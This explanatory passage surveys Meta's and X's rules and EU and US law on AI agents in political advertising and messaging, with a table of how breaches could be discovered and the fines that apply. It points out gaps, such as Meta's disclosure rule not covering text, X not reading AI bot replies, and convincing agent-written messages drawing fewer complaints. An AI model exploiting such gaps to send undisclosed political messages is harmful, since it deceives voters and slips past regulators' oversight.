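Platforms can set stricter conditions than the law and enforce them without going to court. Meta bans fake accounts and coordinated inauthentic behaviour. It allows businesses to use automated chat, but its developer rules require them to tell people that the chat is automated where the law requires it.

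In the United States, Meta makes political advertisers confirm their identity and location and state who paid. They must also disclose realistic images, video or audio that AI has created or altered. This rule does not cover text, so an agent could write the words of a political advert without the advertiser disclosing that. Meta checks adverts before they run, but mostly with software.

X's developer rules require an automated account to state that it is a bot and who is responsible for it. An operator also needs X's written approval before running a bot that uses AI to reply to people, but X does not read the bot's replies. Political advertisers also need X's approval in the countries where it accepts their adverts.

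Meta stopped selling political adverts in the EU in October 2025, blaming the new regulation. Google had already stopped selling them. An agent can no longer buy Facebook adverts for a party there, but it can still write ordinary posts, which are free and carry less information about who is behind them.

### How a breach could come to light

| Rule | What it demands | How someone could discover a breach |
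|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | A person able to oversee and stop a high-risk system | An authority inspects the system's documents and logs |
| AI Act, Article 50, for agents | Disclosure | A recipient complains, or an authority tests the agent |
| AI Act, Article 50, for public-interest text | Disclosure, or review and a responsible publisher | An authority asks for records of the review |
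| AI Act, Article 5 | No manipulation that causes significant harm | Victims complain, or an authority compares messages with their effects |
| EU political advertising regulation | Disclosure and a named sponsor | Readers report an advert, or researchers search public archives |
| US advertising law | An accountable advertiser with evidence for its claims | Customers or competitors complain, and the FTC asks for the evidence |
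| US robocall rules | Consent and truthful caller details | Recipients complain, and telephone companies trace the calls |
| California's bot law | Disclosure | Platform records show that software ran the account |
| Meta's rules | Genuine accounts, and disclosure by political advertisers | Meta finds links between accounts, or users report them |
| X's rules | Disclosure and a responsible operator, with prior approval for AI reply bots | X sees automated behaviour from an account with no label |

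Under the AI Act, anyone can complain to the national authority, which can also investigate on its own initiative. According to the European Commission, the maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. The maximum for a banned practice under Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of turnover. The Omnibus also gave the EU's AI Office power over AI systems built into very large platforms, including the power to demand information and inspect premises.

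The more convincingly an agent writes, the less likely recipients are to complain about a missing AI label. Discovering the breach may therefore depend on the platform or the model's developer noticing that software sent the message.

In the New Hampshire case, the man who made the recording for Kramer told NBC News about it. If an agent had made the recording, investigators might have had no such witness and would have had to rely more on the agent's logs. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 50 has no similar rule for the ordinary agents that send most campaign messages.
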